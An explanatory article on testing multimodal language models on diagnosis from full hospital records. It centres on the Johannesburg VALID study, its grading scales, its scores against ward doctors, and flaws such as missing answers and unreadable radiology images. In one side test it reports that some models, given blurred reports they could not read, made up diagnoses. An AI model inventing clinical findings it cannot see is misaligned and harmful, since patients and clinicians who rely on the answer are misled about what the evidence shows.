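# Testing language models on diagnosis from full hospital records against expert consensus

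## What is tested when a model reads a hospital record

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to what a user gives it. Many models accept images as well as text. Researchers have tested these models on medical diagnosis for several years, mostly with examination questions or short case descriptions, where someone has already picked out the facts that matter. A hospital record is long and repetitive, parts of it may be wrong, and busy people wrote it over several days for purposes other than research. In a full-record test, researchers give a model everything that staff documented during one admission, ask what was wrong with the patient, and grade the reply against a diagnosis that they treat as correct. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) describe one such test, VALID, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*.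 The study drew on 539 admissions to a public hospital in Johannesburg.

### One admission, from arrival to discharge

An invented patient, a 61-year-old woman with diabetes, arrives at an emergency department on a Monday afternoon after four days of fever and breathlessness. A nurse records her vital signs and the time on a chart (temperature 38.7 °C, pulse 112, 28 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation 88%). Within the hour, a junior doctor takes the history, which covers the patient's own account, past illnesses, medicines and family circumstances. The doctor then examines her and finds crackles at the base of the right lung and swollen ankles. Blood goes to the laboratory, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. An admission note goes into the file, with a line near the bottom such as "pneumonia? heart failure? clot on lung? TB?"

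She gets oxygen and antibiotics at once, before anyone knows which of the four is right, as is ordinary practice. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes diagnosis as repeated rounds of gathering information, interpreting it and forming a working diagnosis. Clinicians need only enough certainty to choose the next step of care, and the patient's response to treatment becomes further evidence.

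From Monday evening, several people add to the record in parallel. The laboratory reports blood counts and kidney function. Nurses chart vital signs every few hours and log each dose of medicine. On Tuesday morning a radiologist reads the X-ray and types a report describing a white patch in the right lower lung and an enlarged heart. A senior doctor on the ward round doubts that pneumonia explains the swollen ankles and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries and an ultrasound of the heart. The CT scan on Wednesday shows no clot, and the ultrasound on Thursday shows that her heart pumps weakly. On Friday the laboratory reports that a common pneumonia bacterium has grown from her sputum. By then her kidneys are working less well than when she arrived. She goes home the following Monday, and a doctor writes a discharge summary listing pneumonia, newly found heart failure, acute kidney injury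 and type 2 diabetes.

In the United States, the federal regulation *42 CFR 482.24* (2015) requires a hospital record to contain doctors' orders, nursing notes, medication records, radiology and laboratory reports, vital signs, a discharge summary and a final diagnosis. Staff must add the history and physical examination within 24 hours after admission and complete the whole record within 30 days of discharge. The parts of a record may be stored separately. In Johannesburg, the VALID team had to assemble each record from paper notes, a digital laboratory system and an imaging archive.

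The diagnosis in this case became clearer over several days. Pneumonia was likely on Tuesday and close to certain on Friday, heart failure was unresolved until Thursday, and the kidney injury had not yet occurred on Monday. A model that reads the full record gets Friday's culture result alongside Monday's guesses. If the record includes the discharge summary, the model also gets the ward's final diagnosis, so researchers have to decide which pages to withhold.

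### Primary, secondary and differential diagnosis

The most exact definitions come from the people who turn diagnoses into billing codes. ICD-10-CM is the American version of the International Classification of Diseases. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since October 1, 2026, define the "principal diagnosis" as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". Research papers usually call this the primary diagnosis. The wording goes back to a 1985 federal data standard.

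"After study" means that coders choose the principal diagnosis based on the whole stay, regardless of what the first doctor suspected. "Occasioning the admission" means that it must be the reason the patient came in, which may not be the most serious thing that happened to her. If the invented patient had suffered a stroke on Thursday, pneumonia would still be the principal diagnosis, even though the stroke was more serious.

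The guideline defines secondary diagnoses as "additional clinically significant conditions that affect patient care". A condition qualifies if it requires evaluation, treatment, a procedure, extra nursing or a longer stay. The patient's diabetes and kidney injury both count, but a wrist she broke ten years ago does not.

Two coding rules affect how well hospital codes work as an answer key. When two conditions meet the definition of principal diagnosis equally well, coders may list either one first, so the order can be arbitrary. When a doctor discharges an inpatient with "probable" or "suspected" pneumonia, coders record the pneumonia as if it were established. For outpatients, the CDC rule is to code only what is certain, even if that is just a symptom. Grading models against inpatient codes therefore treats proven and suspected pneumonia as the same.

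A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Monday's line with four question marks is an example. Doctors shorten the list as results arrive, and once one or two candidates remain, they check whether the leading one accounts for all the symptoms and fits the patient, a step the National Academies call diagnostic verification. The differential can therefore change during the stay, whereas the primary and secondary diagnoses are those given at the end. A study that asks a model for all of them tests whether it can name what the patient had and whether it can reconstruct what a sensible doctor would have suspected before the results came in.

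### The parts of a diagnostic accuracy study

Studies that test language models on full hospital records borrow terms from medicine's older method for checking diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. A gold standard is an error-free reference standard. In these studies the index test is the model's written answer, so "index answer" is a handier name.

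Many studies add a comparator, which is another set of diagnoses for the same cases, graded against the same reference standard. In a hospital, the natural comparator is the ward diagnosis, which the treating doctors recorded. Without a comparator, a model's score means little because readers can't tell whether the cases were easy.

STARD is a checklist of 30 items to report in diagnostic accuracy studies. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended it with 18 new or modified items after consulting more than 240 people. These items cover the datasets, how the AI system was evaluated, and possible algorithmic bias.

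The classic accuracy study is poorly suited to a general ward. It takes patients suspected of having one particular condition and measures sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of patients without it who test negative. Both measures need a yes-or-no question, but the question of what is wrong with a patient has hundreds of possible answers, and several can be right at once.

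No single test can settle the diagnosis for every patient. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that most conditions have no single error-free test, even when researchers study one disease at a time. The problem is greater on a mixed ward. A CT scan can show whether a patient has a lung clot and a culture can prove tuberculosis, but doctors diagnose heart failure from an ultrasound together with symptoms and signs, pneumonia from an X-ray together with fever and cough, and delirium from behaviour. Doctors also order a test only when they suspect something, so many patients never had the scan that could have confirmed their diagnosis. VALID, like several other studies, therefore had specialists review each case and agree on a diagnosis.

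### A study that does have a confirming test

In some research, by contrast, one test does settle every case. Zhang, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, studied 301 patients at two hospitals: 101 with liver disease, 92 with lung disease and 108 with breast disease. Surgeons had removed the diseased tissue from every patient, and the reference standard was histopathology, in which pathologists examined that tissue under a microscope.

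The answers being tested came from three mid-2025 models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model read the radiologist's written findings, but not the scans, and diagnosed each patient three times: first from the findings and basic patient details only, then with the complaint or history added, and then with selected laboratory results as well. This produced 2,709 answers. Two raters scored each answer 1 if the core diagnosis matched the pathology and 0 if it did not or if the model gave no definite diagnosis, and a third rater settled disagreements. The models were compared with the conclusion an experienced radiologist had written at the time.

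Radiologists named the right disease in 82 of the 101 liver cases, and the best model did so in 77. In the 92 lung cases, radiologists were right in 80 and the best model in 72. The extra clinical information made no statistically reliable difference to any model. For breast disease the models did slightly better than the radiologists, with 69 to 73 correct out of 108 against 65, but this was partly because of the marking rule. A radiologist who reported a risk category without naming a disease scored zero, although a risk category is a normal way to report a breast scan.

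The comparison was also uneven because the radiologists had probably seen earlier scans and the rest of the patient's file, while the models worked from a few paragraphs. So even when tissue results determine the correct diagnosis, the gap between radiologists and models depends on how the researchers set up the human comparison.

The sample shows a spectrum or case-mix effect, meaning that measured accuracy changes with the kind of patients in the study. As Cohen and colleagues put it, accuracy "is not a fixed property of a test". Surgeons rarely remove a benign lump that looks typical on a scan, so the benign cases in this study probably looked unusual. GPT-4o named none of the 24 benign lung lesions correctly at any level of information. That is a serious failure, but its accuracy could be quite different among ordinary patients with benign lesions.

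Incorporation bias is the inflated accuracy that results when the answer under test helps to form the reference standard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case in their own work. They had no tissue results for the task of assigning breast-cancer risk categories, so they treated the radiologists' conclusions as correct, and the radiologists scored 100%. Hindsight bias is the tendency to find a diagnosis more obvious once the outcome is known. A reviewer who has seen Friday's sputum culture will find it easier to spot pneumonia in Monday's notes than the junior doctor did at the time.

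### Grades, and what researchers compute from them

Right-or-wrong marking suits a single lesion with a single name. For an inpatient with four conditions, researchers more often use a graded scale, usually from 1 to 5. If the reference standard is pneumonia with heart failure, a grader might give 5 to a model that names both, 3 to one that finds only the pneumonia, and 1 to one that answers "lung clot". Bassett and colleagues used four such scales, for the diagnosis, the differential, the clinical reasoning and the safety of the patient if doctors acted on the answer. Researchers routinely average these scores, even though the scores only rank answers and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

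Grading needs judgement, so studies check whether two graders agree. One of the two common measures, Spearman correlation, compares only the order in which graders rank the answers. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If one grader marks four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter grader marks them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 because the order is identical, even though they never gave an answer the same mark. If the stricter grader had given 2, 1, 3 and 4, reversing the bottom two, the correlation would be 0.8.

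Weighted kappa measures agreement on the marks themselves. It compares the disagreement between the graders with the disagreement that chance would produce, and counts a large gap as worse than a small one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The strict colleague above, who marked 1, 2, 3 and 4, differed from the first grader by one point on every answer. Pairing each of the first grader's marks with each of the colleague's gives the average gap expected by chance, which is 1.5 points. Kappa is then 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33, for the same marks that gave a perfect Spearman correlation. Many studies square the gaps, which counts large disagreements more heavily and raises kappa to 0.71 on these marks. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used.

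The last tool, the bootstrap interval, estimates how much a model's mean grade might vary with the sample of cases. Suppose a model's grades on five cases are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3.6. A computer draws five grades at random from these, putting each one back before the next draw. One draw might give 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4.2, and another 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3.0. After many draws (VALID used 1,000), the researchers drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of the means, and the range of those left is the 95% bootstrap interval. Some charts show a 68% interval instead, which is about half as wide, so the label is worth checking before deciding that two models differ.

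The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled. If the reference diagnosis is wrong in one case out of ten, those errors are repeated across the 1,000 draws, and the interval is just as narrow.

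## The Johannesburg study of 539 admissions

VALID (Validation of LLMs versus Doctors in Diagnosis) tested how close ten commercial models come to a specialist consensus, whether they do better than the diagnoses doctors wrote down on the ward, and whether expensive models do better than cheap ones. Most of its researchers work at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, and the Gates Foundation funded it. Bassett and colleagues published the results in April 2026. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading in more detail. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues submitted *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* to JMIR AI in August 2026.

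### The hospital and its patients

Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital is a large public hospital that provides specialist care to a busy urban area. The study drew on patients who left the hospital between March and October 2025, with 425 adults from internal medicine and 114 children from paediatrics. A third of all patients had a disease of the brain or nervous system, 24% had chest disease and 14% had heart disease. Among the children, chest disease was the most common, at 35%. Only two patients had a psychiatric diagnosis.

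The entry rules partly explain this mix. A record needed laboratory results and at least one ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), chest X-ray, CT scan, MRI scan or ultrasound from the same admission. Doctors usually order a brain scan when they suspect a stroke, so stroke patients qualified easily. Patients whom doctors diagnosed from only the history, the examination and a blood test did not qualify.

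The team excluded cases they judged too simple, cases with no presenting complaint, history or examination on file, and cases that lacked the essential test for the suspected condition, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia or a brain scan for suspected stroke. They did not exclude records for lacking a medication list or social history. They left out tests from earlier admissions unless the tests clearly related to the current problem, and they also left out outpatient scans done after discharge.

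Dropping simple cases makes the sample harder than a normal week's intake, but dropping patients who never got the test they needed probably makes it easier, because doctors have to guess in those cases. Bassett and colleagues do not report how many records each rule removed, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

### From paper file to model input

Medical officers (qualified doctors without a specialist registration) transcribed the 539 cases. They gave priority to notes by registrars (doctors training as specialists) and consultants (fully trained specialists), and copied the wording as written. Physicians reviewed the first cases each new medical officer transcribed, proofread every case, and went back to the source where something looked wrong.

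A senior doctor's note usually includes an opinion about what is wrong with the patient. Bassett and colleagues do not describe removing these opinions before the models read the notes. If the opinions stayed in, each model could use the ward doctors' conclusions as well as the test results, and part of its score would be due to their work.

The models received the notes, vital signs and laboratory results as text. The team converted the radiology reports from PDF files into page images and supplied the scans as images too. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, often several hundred, and the team cut any scan file with more than 90 frames down to 90 evenly spaced ones. The remaining slices were up to 10 mm apart, so a small lung nodule could fall between them. The team also kept the default brightness settings, whereas radiologists switch between settings for lung, bone and brain because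 a CT scan holds more shades of grey than a screen can show at once.

They chose 90 images per scan because Anthropic's Claude models then accepted no more than 100 images per request. One shortened scan with a few report pages and X-rays fits under that limit, but two do not. The records that specialists reviewed had a median of 91 images and a maximum of 1,272. The specialists worked from the same shortened scans as the models, along with the radiology reports.

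### Ten models and one prompt

The team tested two models from Anthropic (Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), three from Google (Gemini 3 Pro preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), four from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini) and one from xAI (Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning). They used the companies' APIs and did not train any model on the hospital's data. Each model answered each case once, without web search or other tools. If a request failed because of high demand, the team tried up to five times.

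The team gave all ten models the same prompt, the last of six versions it tried while collecting the records. It used the companies' default settings, except that it set GPT-5.1 to "High" reasoning effort, which makes a model work longer before it answers. GPT-5.1 came first by a small margin, and this setting may have helped.

Bassett and colleagues write that they made all the requests within four weeks in October 2025, but their list of models gives the GPT-5.1 version as 2025-11-13. Unless OpenAI gave them early access, they ran GPT-5.1, which ranked first of the ten models, in mid-November or later. They also write that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 became available only at the end of the study, which fits the later date. The discrepancy does not change the scores.

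The records are not public, so no model can have learned the answers during training, but other researchers cannot repeat the test.

### The Balanced and Discordant subsets

The team had the time and money for pairs of specialists to review 300 of the 539 records and set the reference diagnoses. It chose the cases in two rounds. The first 139, the Balanced subset, were drawn at random from the records then available, with some adjustment to include all the main disease groups.

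For the other 161, the Discordant subset, they looked for cases in which the models disagreed most with the ward. They temporarily treated the ward diagnosis as correct, graded every model's answer against it for patient safety, and averaged the grades for each case. The cases with the lowest averages went to the specialists. For example, if the ward recorded tuberculosis, two models answered lung cancer and the rest answered a fungal infection, the average would be low and the case would qualify, even though the models also disagreed with one another.

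In a Discordant case, the ward or most of the models have probably made a mistake. These cases make up 54% of the 300 reviewed, so the sample contains far more disputed diagnoses than a normal ward would. Rouillard and colleagues report that specialists agreed with the ward in 163 cases and disagreed in 137, or 46%. That figure is not the hospital's error rate, because the team deliberately chose Discordant cases for more than half the sample.

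### Four grades and two composite scores

Every answer received up to four grades from 1 to 5, each measured against what the specialists had written.

- **Diagnosis** compares the model's primary and secondary diagnoses, taken together as one list, with the specialists' list.
- **Differential** compares the conditions that the model thought possible at admission with the specialists' list, and it takes off marks for extra conditions as well as missing ones.
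- **Clinical reasoning** measures how closely the model's explanation matches the specialists' explanation.
- **Patient safety** estimates the risk to the patient if doctors acted on the model's diagnosis instead of the specialists', where 5 means minimal risk.

Grading ten models on 300 cases, with four grades per case, took 12,000 judgements, too many for specialists. Three language models did the grading instead, and the team averaged their scores. This LLM jury was about one point stricter than the specialists, so Bassett and colleagues report both the raw scores and scores calibrated to the specialists' level.

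They combined the grades into two composite scores, with weights fixed in advance. S4 uses all four: 30% each for diagnosis, reasoning and safety, and 10% for the differential. The ward doctors had not recorded their reasoning, so S4 cannot be worked out for them. S3 leaves reasoning out and gives 40% to diagnosis, 20% to the differential and 40% to safety:

S3 = 0.4 × diagnosis + 0.2 × differential + 0.4 × safety

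GPT-5.1 averaged 3.36 for diagnosis, 3.04 for the differential and 3.50 for safety, which gives an S3 of 3.35. The diagnosis and safety grades are related because a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to the wrong treatment. In the specialists' own grading, the correlations among diagnosis, reasoning and safety ran from 0.68 to 0.77, so S3 depends mostly on whether the diagnosis was right.

### How the models and the ward scored

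The table gives each model's average scores over all the cases it answered. These are raw jury scores, except in the column marked as calibrated.

| Source of diagnosis | Cases answered | S3 | S3, calibrated | Diagnosis | Safety | Differential | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 288 | 3.35 | 4.01 | 3.36 | 3.50 | 3.04 | 3.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 3.28 | 3.40 | 2.82 | 3.31 |
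| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 298 | 3.22 | 3.95 | 3.29 | 3.43 | 2.64 | 3.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 287 | 3.19 | 3.95 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 3.37 |
| o3 | 290 | 3.19 | 3.94 | 3.25 | 3.32 | 2.80 | 3.32 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 197 | 3.17 | 3.93 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 288 | 2.93 | 3.80 | 2.98 | 3.06 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 | 2.92 | 3.80 | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.48 | 3.03 |
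| o4-mini | 291 | 2.88 | 3.77 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 2.47 | 2.97 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 195 | 2.87 | 3.76 | 2.91 | 2.98 | 2.57 | 3.01 |
| Ward, all cases | 300 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 2.72 | 2.54 | 1.99 | – |
| Ward, Balanced | 139 | 2.63 | 3.65 | 2.88 | 2.70 | 1.99 | – |
| Ward, Discordant | 161 | 2.39 | 3.50 | 2.58 | 2.39 | 1.99 | – |

Bassett and colleagues divide the results into three clusters that differ at the 95% level. Six models, from GPT-5.1 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, form the top cluster, with S3 scores between 3.17 and 3.35. Grok 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4.1 Opus form the second, at 2.87 to 2.93, and the ward alone forms the third, at 2.50. The order within a cluster is less certain. The team estimates the uncertainty on a model's average at about 3%, or roughly 0.1 points, and GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.11 points.

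GPT-5.1 scores 0.85 points higher than the ward on the raw scale and 0.44 points higher on the calibrated scale. The calibrated scores are the better guide to the size of the gap because they estimate what specialists would have given. The ranking is almost the same on both scales.

The team also compared the diagnoses case by case. GPT-5.1 had a higher S3 than the ward in at least 79% of cases, and the ward had the higher score in at most 18%, with ties making up the rest. Every model beat the ward in at least 62% of cases. In their journal submission, Bassett and colleagues give the range across models as 60–80% and put the probability that the models' average exceeds the ward's at more than 99.9%. The South African press covered the result in May, and Medical Brief's *SA doctors beaten by AI in hospital study* reported that all the models "consistently" outdid the hospital's staff. That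 is true of the averages, but the ward did as well as or better than the weakest model in more than a third of cases.

On the randomly drawn Balanced subset, the ten models averaged 3.20 on S3 and the ward 2.63, so the ward's low score does not depend on the disputed cases. On the Discordant subset, the models averaged 3.01 and the ward 2.39. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the specialists sided with the models more often than with the ward, because the ward's score fell further than that of any model except Claude 4.1 Opus. The published figures support this only weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 0.25 points, slightly more than the ward's 0.24, and the average gap between the models and the ward grew only from 0.57 to 0.62.

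The team also asked whether the models reason clinically or merely match patterns. Across 3,033 answers, the diagnosis and reasoning grades had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues argue that this rules out superficial pattern matching. That inference is too strong, because the reasoning grade measures agreement with the specialists' explanation. A model that names the wrong disease will almost always give a different explanation from the specialists and lose marks on both grades, however it reached its answer.

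### The ward's missing differentials

The ward's lowest grade, 1.99, is for the differential diagnosis. Ward notes often contained no structured list of possible conditions, so this grade may reflect what busy doctors wrote down more than what they considered. The grade counts for 20% of S3, and readers can calculate its share of the ward's deficit from the published table.

Without the differential, the score is the average of diagnosis and safety, which have equal weight in S3. The ward scores 2.63 (the average of 2.72 and 2.54), and GPT-5.1 scores 3.43 (the average of 3.36 and 3.50). The table below shows the same calculation for the lowest-scoring model and for the average of all ten models.

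| What counts | Ward score | Lead of Claude 4.1 Opus | Lead of the ten-model average | Lead of GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 as published | 2.50 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Diagnosis and safety | 2.63 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Diagnosis only | 2.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Removing the differential narrows the average gap between the ward and the models by only about 6%. The models also did poorly on differentials, with grades between 2.47 and 3.04, so the ward was not as far behind them there as its grade of 1.99 suggests.

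The safety grade may still contain some of the same penalty. Rouillard and colleagues explain that the jury judged safety by comparing everything in the two answers, including the differential and the reasoning, and the ward supplied no reasoning. Counting only the diagnosis avoids this problem and cuts the models' average lead by about 30%, from 0.60 to 0.42. Claude 4.1 Opus's lead falls to 0.19, but all ten models remain ahead.

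Some of the remaining lead may come from record-keeping. A ward doctor writes diagnoses for colleagues who know the patient, and may leave out a mild anaemia that needs no action. The models were prompted for a full set of diagnoses, and the specialists were compiling a full set too. Bassett and colleagues write that the comparison does not imply that the clinicians underperformed, since the ward diagnoses were made on crowded wards with little time.

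### Answers that could harm a patient

A model can score well on average and still give a few dangerous answers. The jury's instructions defined a safety grade of 1 as critical harm likely, meaning the wrong treatment could kill the patient or cause severe permanent illness. A grade of 2 meant major harm was probable, such as organ damage or a dangerous delay.

Bassett and colleagues count the cases in which the average jury score fell below 2. These made up 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1; 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o3; 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash; 16% for Grok 4.1; and 18% for o4-mini and Claude 4.1 Opus. For the ward, they made up 20% of cases in the Balanced subset and 23% in the Discordant one. By this count, the best models gave about half as many dangerous answers as the ward.

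It is unclear which score the team counted. They report using the patient safety score in the text but S3 in the table's caption. An answer with a 3 for diagnosis, a 3 for the differential and a 1 for safety has an S3 of 2.2, so a count based on S3 would miss it, although the jury thought critical harm likely. The cut-off is also unclear. The table's headings refer to scores below 2, but the discussion refers to scores of 2 or less. If only scores below 2 count, a case in which all three graders gave a 2 would be left out, even though all of them thought major harm probable.

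With calibrated scores and a threshold of 2.5, the share of low scores falls below 3% for the ward and every model. These rates are much too low, because calibration replaces each jury grade with the average grade that specialists gave to similar answers, and averages are seldom near the bottom of a scale. Rouillard and colleagues report that the jury badly misjudged four of the answers to which specialists had given a safety grade of 1 or 2, and that these four were 4.2% of such answers. That implies about 95 such answers among the 330 that specialists graded, or 29%. Of the 330, 30 came from the ward and the rest from 23 models, some of them older and weaker than the final ten. Even so, the raw rates of 10–18% look closer to the specialists' view than the calibrated ones.

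A model with the right answer can also get a low safety grade if the specialists chose the wrong reference diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues warn of this, and a separate check of 20 disputed cases by senior doctors suggests that it happens.

### Cases that Claude did not answer

The two Claude models answered only about 65% of the 300 cases because they accepted at most 100 images per request. OpenAI's models, with a limit of 500 images, and Grok, with a limit of 10 megabytes of data, answered about 96%. Google's models accepted 3,000 images and answered more than 99%.

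Bassett and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the cases it answered, so a missing answer cost nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's S3 of 3.17 covers 197 cases, and it gave no answer for the other 103. The harshest alternative is to give each missing answer the lowest possible grade, 1:

(197 × 3.17 + 103 × 1) ÷ 300 = 2.42

That is below the ward's 2.50. The same penalty for missing answers lowers Claude 4.1 Opus to 2.22, while the other eight models still score at least 2.82, well above the ward. Claude 4.5 Sonnet would score above the ward again if each missing answer received any grade above 1.22.

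The authors give two reasons for not penalising missing answers. They argue that the image limits were decisions by the companies in October 2025 and would probably loosen a good deal within 24 months. They also note that the share of cases a model can answer depends on how many CT and MRI scans the sample includes, so a penalty would reflect the sample more than the model's ability to diagnose.

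They then checked whether the Claude models had benefited from skipping the cases with the most images. On the 195 cases that all ten models answered, Claude 4.5 Sonnet again scored 3.17 and the ward 2.50, GPT-5.1 slipped from 3.35 to 3.32, and the same three models ranked highest. The skipped cases were therefore not much harder than the rest, and the averages fairly measure the quality of the answers a model gives.

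A hospital choosing a model in 2025 would also have needed to know about the missing answers. In practice, the ward's own diagnosis would have stood for the third of patients for whom Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave none. The ward scored about 2.50 on those cases, the same as on the others. Using Claude's diagnosis where it gave one and the ward's where it did not gives an S3 of about 2.94, which is better than the ward alone and about level with Grok 4.1.

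The study's forecast about the limits came true in little more than a year. As of November 2026, Claude models accept up to 600 images per request, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. Models that can take in only 200,000 tokens (small units of text or image) at a time still have the limit of 100. OpenAI now allows 1,500 images and 512 megabytes per request, up from 500 images and 50 megabytes. VALID's largest record, with 1,272 images, would fit within OpenAI's image limit but not Anthropic's. Nearly all the others would fit within both.

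The companies have also replaced the models that VALID tested. Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude 4.1 Opus is no longer on its list of models that read images. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and plans to shut down o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini. VALID's scores therefore describe the models of late 2025, and soon nobody will be able to repeat the tests on several of them.

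### The unreadable radiology reports

The team had mistakenly shrunk every radiology report to an image of 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read, and noticed only when they analysed the cases that went to the senior doctors. Anthropic warns developers that Claude may make mistakes or invent things when an image is smaller than 200 pixels. The researchers made new images 512 pixels wide and reran all the cases. The scores in the tables above come from the second run.

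The researchers kept the first set of results, so they could measure how much a readable report affected the models' scores. The scans were the same in both runs. The table gives the average S4 for the seven models with results from both runs.

| Model | Readable reports | Unreadable reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.90 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.05 | 0.21 |
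| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.98 | 2.82 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.26 | 3.17 | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.90 | 2.91 | −0.01 |

Readable reports raised scores by an average of 0.16 points, or between 5% and 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.37 points, which is large given that the best and worst models were only 0.49 apart on S4. With unreadable reports, it would have scored about the same as Claude 4.1 Opus.

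The Claude models may have lost little because they had answered only the cases with fewer images. Those patients had fewer CT and MRI scans, and so fewer long reports to miss. Bassett and colleagues consider the Claude 4.1 Opus result an unexplained anomaly. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 have no results with unreadable reports, which again suggests that the team added these models late.

In a small side test, the team gave models the blurred, unreadable reports without any scans, and some models made up diagnoses. The first run may therefore have included errors that would not have occurred if the reports had been left out.

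The accident also leaves it unclear how well the models read the scans. A radiology report contains a radiologist's conclusion, so a model with a readable report can repeat that conclusion without interpreting the images. The team did not run the models with the reports but without the scans, which would have shown what the images added. Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CTs or MRIs, and OpenAI calls its models unsuitable for specialised medical images like CT scans. VALID provides evidence about how models perform when a radiologist has already described the scans in the record, but much weaker evidence about how they would perform in hospitals that have a scanner but no radiologist to write the report.

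The mistake may also have affected which cases were chosen. The team discovered it after picking the Discordant subset, so the model answers used to find disagreements with the ward probably came from models that could not read the reports. Some of the subset's 161 cases may be there because a model missed a finding that the radiologist had written down.

### Cost per case

The models differed far more in price than in performance. Grok 4.1 cost about 1 US cent per case, GPT-5 Mini about 2, GPT-5.1 about 15 and Gemini 3 Pro about 50. GPT-5 Mini's S3 was within 5% of GPT-5.1's, and Grok's was within 13%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest price per token and the lowest score.

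The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a case. Gemini 3 Pro's listed prices were close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used about five times as many tokens per case as the other models because its default settings process images in high resolution. Grok's cost is an estimate based on the average token use of other models, because the team could not get its token counts. Bassett and colleagues name Grok 4.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the best value. Every other model gave worse answers than at least one of these four that cost the same or less.

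The researchers estimate that a pair of South African specialists costs about $40 per case, based on their salaries and time. At a reported Nigerian public salary of about $1,200 a year, the estimate falls to about $2. Even Gemini 3 Pro costs a quarter of that, and Grok is 200 to 4,000 times cheaper than a pair of specialists. "We are entering the era of cheap, good-quality (AI) diagnosis," Bassett told the South African press, as Medical Brief reported.

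Specialists are an odd cost comparison, because no hospital pays two of them to review every finished file. The estimates also leave out the labour of preparing the records. Medical officers had to capture each case and physicians had to proofread it before a model could read it. In a hospital that still keeps paper notes, that work could easily cost more than the model.

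## Scoring primary and secondary diagnoses together

VALID's diagnosis grade does not depend on which condition a model lists as primary. Bassett and colleagues combined the primary and secondary diagnoses into one list because the models sometimes named the same conditions as the specialists but swapped primary and secondary. They considered this a "non-essential difference" but do not report how often it happened. The jury graded the ward's diagnoses the same way, so the decision affects the study's main comparison.

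### Why the order can be arbitrary

Some patients have two illnesses that could each be called the main one. VALID's published examples include a patient with new jaundice, for whom the specialists gave acute hepatitis B as the primary diagnosis and HIV as the secondary one. The model's answer was also hepatitis B, made worse by advanced HIV and a recent return to HIV drugs. The specialists rated this explanation 5 out of 5. Another doctor could have put HIV first and still agreed on everything that was wrong with the patient.

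Countries also differ in which condition they code as the main one. *Coding mechanisms for main condition in ICD-11* (Quan, Steinum and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with pain in the upper abdomen and turns out to have had a heart attack. Three days later the patient has a stroke and stays for another month. American coders would record the heart attack as the main condition, because it was the reason for admission as understood at the end of the stay. Canadian coders would record the stroke, because it used the most hospital resources. Under a rule based on the initial complaint, the main condition would be abdominal pain. If researchers used these codes as the answer key, a model that answered "heart attack" would be marked correct under the American codes but incorrect under the Canadian ones.

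Countries define the main condition differently. In an international survey, *Exploring the differences in ICD and hospital morbidity data collection features*, 14 of 26 countries defined it by the reason for admission and 9 by resource use. The World Health Organization uses the reason for admission in ICD-11, the newest version of the classification, with separate tags for the first complaint and the condition that used the most resources.

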